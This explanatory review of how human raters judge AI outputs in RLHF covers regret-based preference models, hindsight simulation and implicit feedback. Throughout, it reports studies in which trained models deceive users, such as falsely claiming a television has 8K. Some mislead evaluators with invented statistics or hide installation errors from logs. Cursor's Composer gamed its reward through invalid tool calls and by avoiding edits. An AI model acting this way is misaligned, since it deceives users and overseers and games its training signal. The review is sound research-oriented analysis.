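| Intent | Answer the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly | No, but the rater has to guess what the user wanted |
| Harm | Cause no injury or damage to property, and give no bad real-world advice | Yes |
| Truth | Do not invent details or state clear falsehoods | No |
| Manner | Write clearly, do not ramble, treat people with respect | Rarely |

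To tell good advice from bad, a rater needs some idea of what would happen to a person who took it. The other checks mostly concern the text, the facts or the user's wishes.

When these aims conflict, the instructions usually put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. The exception is an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but this doesn't apply to high-stakes tasks such as medical or legal advice, so a rater who applies it has to consider how much harm a mistake could do. In borderline cases, raters are told to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. They might decide by imagining how the advice would work out, or by which reply they liked.

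Ouyang and colleagues told the raters who produced InstructGPT's training comparisons to put helpfulness to the user first. Only for the final evaluations did they tell raters to put truth and harmlessness first, so the reward model was trained on different priorities from those used to judge the finished model.

In its early instructions, Anthropic left much more to raters, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply.

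Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. For the user with a burst pipe, the rater who values actionable advice prefers the reply that says where the valve is, while the one who values emotional support may prefer the reply that begins by calming the user down. Each rater could give the same answer every time, so asking them again would not reveal that they are applying different standards.

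Raters also have different amounts of time. Contractors for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web and cited what it found, worked from a 17-page manual and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. In that time they could check whether a cited page supported a claim, but they couldn't find out how anyone fared after following the answer.

The wording of a question can determine whether raters need to predict consequences. In a small survey, Ghafouri and colleagues asked people whether an accurate and helpful response to a given prompt would be "harmful in the real world", which requires a prediction. For other items they asked "How much do you like this answer?", which people can answer without considering what anyone will do with the response.

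### Confidence, wording and chance

Instructions show what developers wanted raters to judge, but raters may respond to something else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used language models to write responses that varied in how assertive they sounded, and had people mark specific errors in responses as well as score them overall. People noticed fewer of the factual errors in assertive responses. They also gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall scores.

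The confident pitch for the single share benefited from this weakness. Raters may value confidence for its own sake, or they may want true answers and mistake confident ones for true ones. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell raters which claims are false before they choose. Raters who had only been fooled would then reject the confident but false response, while those who liked its tone might still choose it.

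A rater may also have no view to report. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same survey question months apart gave close to random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same is true of some ratings of AI responses. They looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

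In 44 cases, the same person gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave nobody a reason to prefer anything, and 14 as preferences the rater had formed on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. These labels are the researchers' own interpretations, and the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers picked the cases for being inconsistent.

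Their second dataset, PluriHarms, allows a cleaner test of whether raters forecast harm. It contains pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In one pair, both prompts ask how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A good answer to either would do the same damage, so someone scoring expected damage should rate them alike. The average ratings were 80 and 65 out of 100, and one person gave 100 to the first and 0 to the second. Across three such pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

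The two wordings in a pair often got similar average ratings even when individual raters scored them differently. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49 because some raters scored the first wording higher and others the second.

For a reward model, it matters a good deal whether they cancel. Suppose that raters who have a view choose response A over B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If 30% of raters choose at random instead, A wins

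0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%

of comparisons, and the gap shrinks to about 1.27. A still scores higher. Random choices dilute whatever the other raters are measuring, but a form of words that pushes most raters the same way becomes part of what the score measures.

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency biases harm labels in one direction. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Their main result is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulated votes among five raters at a time, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 did when only the less consistent half voted. The appendix does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%, so the percentage warrants some caution.

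The measure of inconsistency is also open to doubt. It compares how widely a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how widely they vary overall, so someone who carefully separated mild privacy questions from serious ones could count as inconsistent. The study shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that the stricter raters were the ones with real preferences.

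### Wrongness and punishment

If raters don't reliably track harm, they may be responding to the intent that a response seems to express. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), Fiery Cushman asked participants to judge people in short stories that varied what the person wanted, what the person believed would happen, and whether anyone came to harm. Participants' judgements of how wrong an act was depended mainly on the person's wants and beliefs. Their judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether the person had caused harm.

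Two cooks each serve a guest a sauce containing nuts, believing the guest can eat it, and one guest falls ill. Going by Cushman's findings, people would tend to see the two acts as about equally wrong but give a harsher punishment to the cook whose guest fell ill.

A rater who compares two new responses cannot punish anyone for a result, because nothing has happened yet. The stories give only modest support for concluding that raters must therefore be judging intent. Participants knew from the stories what the person wanted and believed, whereas a rater has to guess at a model's apparent intent from its wording. Participants also judged whether someone had acted wrongly, while a rater usually has to say which of two replies is more helpful, and a cold, self-important reply can be the more helpful one.

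Raters who pay attention to belief can also pay attention to consequences. When an adviser recommends a share they expect to fall, we condemn them because of the loss they foresaw. Cushman's work therefore suggests that raters who see no results will consider the apparent state of mind behind a response, but not that they will ignore its likely consequences. His findings on punishment apply more directly to the user who gives a thumbs-down a month after losing $5,000, because that user knows about the loss.

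### Judging a gamble by its result or by the decision

The most direct test of whether people judge results or decisions uses clips from a game. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two accounts of how someone chooses between short clips of an agent's behaviour. Earlier work, including the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, had assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the total reward the agent collects during the clip. If r_t is the reward at step t, then

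partial return = Σ r_t

Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose moves fall less far short of the best available:

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from situation s with the best possible play, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total after making move a in s and then playing as well as possible. Regret is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is 0 for the best move and positive for any other. Advantage is regret with the sign reversed, Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

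Knox and colleagues use a gamble to show how the two accounts come apart. An agent can play safe and receive 0, or take a risk that wins r half the time and loses 10 the other half. The risk has an expected value of 0.5 × r − 0.5 × 10. If r is 11, that is +0.5 and the agent should gamble. If r is 9, it is −0.5 and the agent should play safe. There are three possible clips:

| Clip | Partial return, r = 11 | Regret, r = 11 | Partial return, r = 9 | Regret, r = 9 |
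|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gambles and wins | +11 | 0 | +9 | 0.5 |
| Gambles and loses | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 |

A rater who judges by partial return ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last, whether r is 11 or 9. A rater who judges by regret ranks the win and the loss equally, because the same decision led to both. This rater prefers even a lost gamble to the safe choice when r is 11, and prefers the safe choice even to a winning gamble when r is 9. Jackson would likewise judge Jill's choice of drug by what she could expect when she made it.

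The gamble also shows a problem with learning from raters who judge results. If these raters never make mistakes, they make the same choices at r = 11 and r = 9, so no number of comparisons can reveal whether the agent should gamble. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, those based on regret are always enough to recover the best behaviour, whereas those based on partial return sometimes aren't.

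Raters' mistakes can supply some of the missing information. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who judges by partial return would wrongly choose the safe clip over the win about 12 times in 100,000 if r is 9, and about twice in 100,000 if r is 11. In principle, one could work out the size of the prize from these error rates, but this would take an enormous number of comparisons.

### The delivery game

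To see which account describes real people, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the game. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Each coin earns $1 and each roadblock costs $1. The researchers taught participants these amounts, told them the goal was to make as much money as possible, and let them drive the van.

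Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. In one such pair, the van could make two moves on ordinary road in each clip, towards the destination in the first and away from it in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −$2. The first has a regret of 0 if it follows the best route, while the second has a regret of $4, because the van has spent $2 driving the wrong way and will have to spend $2 driving back. Someone who counts only the money spent in each clip should be indifferent between them.

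After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They scored each account's predictions of those preferences using the penalty that reward-model training minimises, where lower is better. Guessing at 50% scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62, and regret scored 0.57.

A penalty of 0.62 means that partial return assigned a geometric mean probability of about 54% to the choices people actually made. Regret assigned them about 57%. Regret predicts the choices better, but it leaves most of the variation in them unexplained. Knox and colleagues expected some departures from regret, because they had designed the game so that bad moves would be easy to spot and the best moves hard to find.

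When the researchers looked only at pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, so the money spent in the clips could not explain the preference. People were taking account of where the van could go next, which the clips did not show.

The regret account was also more useful for training. With small sets of human preferences, it more often led to a reward function that made the van drive almost perfectly. With large sets, both accounts led to almost perfect driving, though regret usually did slightly better.

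The experiment shows that people look beyond what a clip contains, but not whether they would forgive a good decision that turned out badly. The van always went where the player sent it, so participants never had to judge the gamble. Without chance in the game, regret depends on the money made in the clip and on how much the van's prospects changed, and a good decision can't have an unlucky result.

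### Reward or advantage

Knox and colleagues later used the regret account to interpret the scores of the reward models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants as advantages. These models are fitted only so that differences between their scores predict raters' choices. If raters choose by regret, the scores will therefore approximate advantages, even though developers call them rewards.

The difference matters in a conversation with several turns. Suppose a user's laptop won't start, a repair is worth 10 to the user, and each turn subtracts 1. The assistant can ask which light is flashing, and will then be certain to solve the problem on the next turn. Or it can guess immediately, with a 40% chance of being right, and the user will leave whether or not the guess is right.

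| Reply | Expected result of this turn | Expected total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the light | −1 | −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 | 0 |
| Guess at once | −1 + 0.4 × 10 = 3 | 3 | −5 |

Standard RLHF ignores later turns, so a reward model that had learned the expected result of each turn would train the assistant to guess. If the reward model had learned advantage instead, the assistant would learn to ask, because the score would already include the value of the next turn. Knox and colleagues offer this as a better justification for standard RLHF, which works well in practice but is otherwise hard to defend.

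An advantage of 0 doesn't mean that the user will do well. If the laptop is beyond repair, the best reply may be to say so, and that reply has an advantage of 0 even though the user still has a broken laptop. The score would measure how the expected consequences of the available replies compare, but not how good they are.

Treating advantage as reward is harmless as long as the best move in every situation scores exactly 0. A fitted model won't meet this condition, which can cause problems when its scores are summed over many steps. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that an agent would loop forever if its learned scores summed to more than 0 on some circular route. Similarly, an assistant trained on summed scores might gain by prolonging a conversation if its best reply at every turn scored a little above 0. Standard RLHF avoids this because it doesn't sum scores across turns.

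The argument depends on raters choosing by regret, and the evidence for that comes from a task in which people judged how a van moved on a grid. Language-model training can't easily confirm it, because training on single replies produces the same program whether we call the score reward or advantage. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, acknowledge that training on single replies largely removes the difference between the accounts. We can therefore treat advantage as a coherent interpretation of the score that fits the forecast view well, but the success of RLHF isn't evidence that raters choose by regret.

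### Steering people towards one standard

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues returned to the delivery game to test whether researchers could change which standard people use. They tried to push some participants towards partial return and others towards regret. In one experiment they displayed the partial return or regret beside each clip, in another they taught people to calculate it, and in a third they changed only the question. The table shows how often each standard correctly predicted the choices of people left alone and of people steered towards it.

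| Method | Partial return: left alone → steered | Regret: left alone → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Display the amounts | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the standard | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every experiment, regret predicted the choices of people the experimenters did not try to influence better than partial return did, which supports the 2022 result. People also seem to find regret more reasonable. Those taught to use regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7 on average, while those taught partial return rated theirs at 4.2.

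But the preference is easy to change. Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised the fit with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already judging by something close to that. Each group in the last three experiments had only nine or ten people, so the percentages are rough.

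What a score measures therefore depends partly on the questions raters are asked. Developers can ask for forecasts, and the same raters may judge a reply differently if asked how it looks right now. All of these experiments used games with known payoffs, so it remains untested whether the effect is as large when people compare paragraphs of advice.

### Luck, and what raters believe about the agent

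In one follow-up experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added chance by putting tunnels on the grid. A van that entered one tunnel came out of another, chosen at random. Entering was worth the risk when the van was far from its destination but not when it was close. A clip could therefore show a wise decision with an unlucky result, as in the gamble.

The researchers compared regret, which ignores luck, with a measure that counts both the money made in the clip and the prospects from where the van actually ended up. Among ten people who received no steering, the measure that includes luck predicted 67.8% of choices and regret predicted 65.9%. With only ten people, that difference is far too small to show which measure predicts better. The researchers asked another ten people which path reflected better decision-making, and regret predicted 61.2% of their choices, although that drop could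 also be chance. People clearly consider what is likely to happen next, but it is still unclear whether they also rate a sound decision lower when it has bad luck.

The question doesn't arise for most raters of language models, because nobody has acted on the reply and luck has not affected the result. Their difficulty is predicting what will happen next, including how the agent itself will behave. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who recommends it for a clumsy driver may send the car over the edge.

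Regret as Knox and colleagues define it assumes perfect play after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues replace this with whatever play the rater expects from the agent. Suppose a risky move leads to a point where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10 depending on what it does next, while a safe move gives 0. If the agent makes the right choice with probability p, the risky move is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

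A rater who puts p at 80% values the move at +6 and prefers it. If the trained agent succeeds only 30% of the time, the move is worth −4, and the rater has taught the agent to take a losing risk. A rater who underestimates the agent teaches it to be too cautious.

Dandekar and colleagues then primed people to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities, and this significantly changed which behaviour people preferred. The study comes close to the test for a forecast score, in which the rater's expectations change while the behaviour stays the same. It is better evidence that people forecast than the delivery game alone, where people's expectations were inferred from the layout of the grid. Similarly, someone rating a language model might approve a bold plan for reorganising a user's files on the assumption that the model will carry it out carefully, and reject the plan after hearing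 that the model often deletes things.

Raters can also think about the consequences of their own ratings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed those answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm. Such a rater might reject a harmless joke about a colleague because they don't want the model to learn to mock people. That rating is based on a forecast of the model's future behaviour and may have nothing to do with the joke's effect on the user.

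### A game with only one goal

The delivery game gives good evidence that people look ahead when they choose, but almost none about whether they care more about consequences or about rules. Knox and colleagues told everyone that the goal was money. They then removed the data of people who did badly on a test of the game's rules or who ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. In the later experiments, the correct answer to a test question about the goal was "to maximize profit". Someone who cared about something else had little opportunity to show it, and their data might have been removed.

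The two accounts that the researchers compared are also both about consequences. Partial return measures the reward already received, while regret is based on the reward one could expect. When regret explains raters' judgements better, that means expected results explain them better than the results shown in the clip. The comparison did not include an account in which raters judge by a rule.

A small change to the game would test whether participants follow a rule when breaking it saves money. Suppose the delivery company bans its vans from brick roads, but a brick shortcut costs $3 less than the permitted route. The researchers could tell participants that the shortcut is perfectly safe, that nobody will find out and that there will be no fine. Anyone who still preferred the permitted route would be giving up $3 to keep the rule.

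## What changes when the score waits for the consequences

In the delivery game, raters knew the map and the cost of every move. Someone rating a shopping assistant may know only what the assistant has told them, so they forecast the outcome mostly from the text they are judging. Liang and colleagues tested whether training goes better if raters first find out how the purchase turned out, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

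### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. An honest assistant says so, and the customer buys nothing. If the assistant instead claims that the cheapest set has 8K, the customer happily buys it and discovers the lie only after switching it on.

The foresight value defined earlier averages the customer's benefit over b(z), their beliefs about the world after the conversation. The hindsight value replaces those beliefs with the predictions P of a world model, which in this study is a language model that simulates what happens next:

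V_hindsight = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from P

The benefit U depends on both the state of the world s and the customer's state of mind z, because z determines what they buy. P must not depend on what the assistant said, which researchers can ensure by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The assistant can then raise the hindsight value only by changing what the customer does, but it can raise the foresight value just by making the customer more optimistic.

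Liang and colleagues score the customer's benefit as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the customer's requirement. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest costs $1,438 scores 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77. In the shop with no 8K televisions, the honest answer scores 0 in both foresight and hindsight. The lie scores +1 in foresight, because the customer thinks they have found the cheapest suitable set, and −1 in hindsight.

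### The shopping experiment

The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants. Each scenario offered three products, each with eight features. The assistant could see every detail, but the customer had to ask for it.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two stores, decided what to buy, and judged which store had served it better. In the RLHF condition it compared the stores straight away, while in the RLHS condition it was first told whether its purchase met its requirement. The training set for the shopping task contained 10,000 comparisons.

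After reinforcement learning on immediate comparisons, Llama-2-7B received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average benefit was −0.71. Since no customer's benefit can be below −1, at least 71% of them must have bought something that failed their requirement. When the comparisons were made with hindsight instead, the average rating fell to 0.41, but the average benefit rose to +0.18.

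Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant, using versions of Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Participants received a shopping requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
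|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The regret rate here is how often people regretted their decision, not the shortfall in expected reward that "regret" meant in the delivery game.

A developer with only the immediate ratings would have judged the two assistants about equally good. For the RLHF assistant, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people did.

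The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 shows that real people's ratings can respond strongly to consequences. But the second question asked about their long-term satisfaction in light of what they had just learned, so the drop is weaker evidence that they would have thought about consequences unprompted. Their purchases were also imaginary.

### Why an imperfect simulator can help

Gupta (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Downstream Feedback*, writes a rating given before any outcome as

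rating = W + B

where W is the true benefit of a response and B is its persuasion bias, the amount by which it makes itself look better than it is. In the television shop, the honest answer has W = 0 and B = 0. The lie has W = −1 and B = +2, so it scores +1 and wins. Training on such ratings rewards a rise in B just as much as a rise in W.

A simulator that never receives the conversation can't be influenced by it. Suppose it wrongly treats an ordinary television as 8K one time in ten. The lie then scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 on average, still worse than the 0 for honesty. In this example, lying scores higher than honesty only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. Liang and colleagues also tried a much weaker simulator, the same small model they were training as the assistant. The average benefit was +0.12, a little below the +0.18 with the large simulator but far above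 −0.71.

Removing the reward for false optimism doesn't guarantee good advice. In the example of the user with $10,000, a simulator might put the share's chance of rising at 40% when the true figure is 10%. It would then value buying the share at 0.4 × $15,000 − 0.6 × $5,000 = +$3,000, which is more than the $2,000 from clearing the debt. A policy trained on these results would learn to recommend the share. Exaggerating the odds to the user would not increase its reward, but the user would still probably lose money.

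Scoring simulated consequences therefore still means scoring a forecast. The simulated user's result stays the same even if the real share goes up. Simulation changes who makes the forecast and whether the response can influence it.

Each of the study's three tasks (shopping, restaurant recommendations and choosing online courses) also had a requirement that the researchers could check against a list of features. Few requests for advice come with such a list. The study's 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are also far smaller than the leading assistants. The use of simulated raters may be a smaller limitation. When 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, the majority preferred the same store as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten, although ten scenarios are too few to reveal uncommon disagreements.

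How far ahead the simulation runs matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that if hindsight covers N steps, the difference it finds between two policies is within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference, where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, on a total that can't exceed 10. After 50 steps it is at most 0.05. A television reveals its resolution on the first evening, but if each step is a month, 50 steps is more than four years.

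### More convincing without being more correct

Raters can also misjudge facts that are already settled, such as whether a program works. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

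Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. For the question-answering task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

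| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than chance.

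Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. This is partly because training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. On the question task, the trained model got better at inventing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

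When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more correct, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward is therefore a better explanation for the misleading outputs than reinforcement learning itself. However, the models had only 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

Correctness is a property of the answer, so this experiment didn't measure consequences. But it weakens one defence of the forecast view, which is that raters can predict results well enough if they look carefully. A rater who carefully predicts what a program will do for its user starts by judging whether the program works, and these evaluators became worse at that.

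### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what goes wrong when the rater cannot see some of the relevant facts. In the main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

If G(s) is how good a course of events s really is, and o is what the rater sees of it, the rater scores

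G_obs = E[G(s)], with s drawn from B(o)

where B(o) is what the rater believes happened, having seen o. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, a failed installation with the error hidden is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. (These numbers are invented.) A rater who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The empty log scores 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, while an honest error message scores −5. Hiding the error makes the true result worse and the score better. It stops paying only if the rater's suspicion rises above 5/6, or about 83%.

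Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors deceptive inflation. A suspicious rater creates a different problem, which they call overjustification. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job. The agent can then score better by printing a long report that the rater would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

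They prove that if the policy RLHF favours earns less true reward than the best policy, and the best policy scores lower under RLHF, then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also covers direct preference optimization, because the stored comparisons reflect the same mistaken beliefs.

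Waiting helps only if the missing facts eventually reach the rater. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop sells two, for $950 and $770. An assistant trained with hindsight says that only the $950 machine has them. The customer buys it, finds that the racks do adjust, and has no reason to complain because they never hear about the cheaper machine. The true benefit is 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81 instead of 1. In a separate condition, the researchers gave the rater the full set of facts, which a real shopper would rarely get.

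### Hearts, copies and complaints

Real users sometimes find out how a response worked out, and developers can record what those users do next. Silver and Sutton's argument for rewards from the world applies to this behaviour only as far as the behaviour reflects the outcome.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether people would add a heart to a message from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers combined this model with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline.

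Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and its tone became more "bubbly". A model trained with too much weight on hearts could learn to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" The prediction model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

People often give hearts as they close a conversation, before they have time to follow any advice in it. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages new users gave hearts to on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But people also return to things that do them no good, and cheerful users may both give more hearts and come back more often. The researchers warn that retention itself is much harder for a reward model to predict.

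Other signals come from behaviour that users don't intend as feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying as depending on both whether users like a response and whether they bother to copy it. Someone with a leak who reads that the valve is under the sink and closes it has benefited a great deal without copying anything. If a developer counts every uncopied response as bad, the model will learn to write responses that people copy.

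A follow-up message carries more information. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The paper's method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its reply if it had seen the complaint first. Training then discourages the words that the complaint makes less likely and encourages those it makes more likely. Unlike in standard RLHF, the complaint changes how training treats the reply that provoked it.

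The user in that example had already received the bad reply, so their complaint is about something that happened. Many follow-ups come too early to report what happened. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which steers a model using such messages, says they reveal the user's subjective satisfaction. It also notes that a follow-up may just move the task along without judging the previous reply.

### Code that people accept and keep

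Programming assistants have an advantage over financial advisers, in that users often act on their suggestions within seconds. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit, which they accept by pressing the Tab key. Three of its engineers, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains on those decisions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, making a suggestion earns

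0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and benefited from fewer interruptions by bad ones. But the key press records a programmer's belief that the code is useful, so an accepted suggestion with a well-hidden bug gets the same 0.75 reward as a good one.

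Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that users' feedback arrives within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, and that Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

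An edit that stays in the code has survived some use, so it is better evidence of benefit than a key press. But it may also have stayed because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

Composer learned to get reward in ways that didn't involve writing better code. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a broken command to read a file. The model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

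Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, because each attempt shows up as a problem the developers can fix. That is plausible for a model that stops editing, but less so for the kind of program that Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved, which caused its users no visible trouble.

### Scoring a whole conversation

In the example of the broken laptop, an assistant that cared only about the current turn guessed at once, while the better one asked which light was flashing. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, change the reward so that it counts what happens in later turns. The score of a reply m is

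E[R(conversation so far, m, later turns)]

where the average is over continuations that a language model writes while playing the user. The score R adds three things. The first measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. Another is a penalty for length, because long conversations take up the user's time. The last is a mark from 0 to 1 from a language model that judges how engaging the conversation was.

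The simulation ran at most three turns ahead. In tests with simulated users, the best-performing version solved 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the same base model prompted to ask helpful questions. Its programs passed 13.0% of the time, compared with 11.0%. Interactivity scores rose much more, from 46 to 60 out of 100 in mathematics and from 62 to 92 in document writing, but training had rewarded interactivity directly. In a separate study, 201 people judged assistants that helped them write documents. Satisfaction rose by 17.6%, and the time they spent fell by 10.4%.

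The time saved benefits the user, and it came from what happened after each reply. But the reward covers nothing after the conversation ends, including whether anyone reads or acts on the document. It depends on whether the document resembles the one the simulated user had in mind.

### Simulated users who take the advice

In Gupta's June 2026 proposal, several simulated users with different circumstances act on the response, a program or a model grades what happens to each of them, and the average grade is the reward. Unlike Liang and colleagues' set-up, it uses a panel of users, which matters when the same advice suits some people and harms others. Gupta offers proofs but no experiments.

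The proofs depend on the simulated grades matching people's true welfare, at least for most of the panel. For the rest, Gupta calculates how many easily fooled users it takes to corrupt the score. Suppose an honest response is worth 0.60 to everyone, and a flattering one is worth 0.58 but gets a perfect 1 from users who respond to flattery. The flattering response wins if those users make up more than

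(0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 4.8%

of the panel. At 5%, its average is 0.95 × 0.58 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.601.

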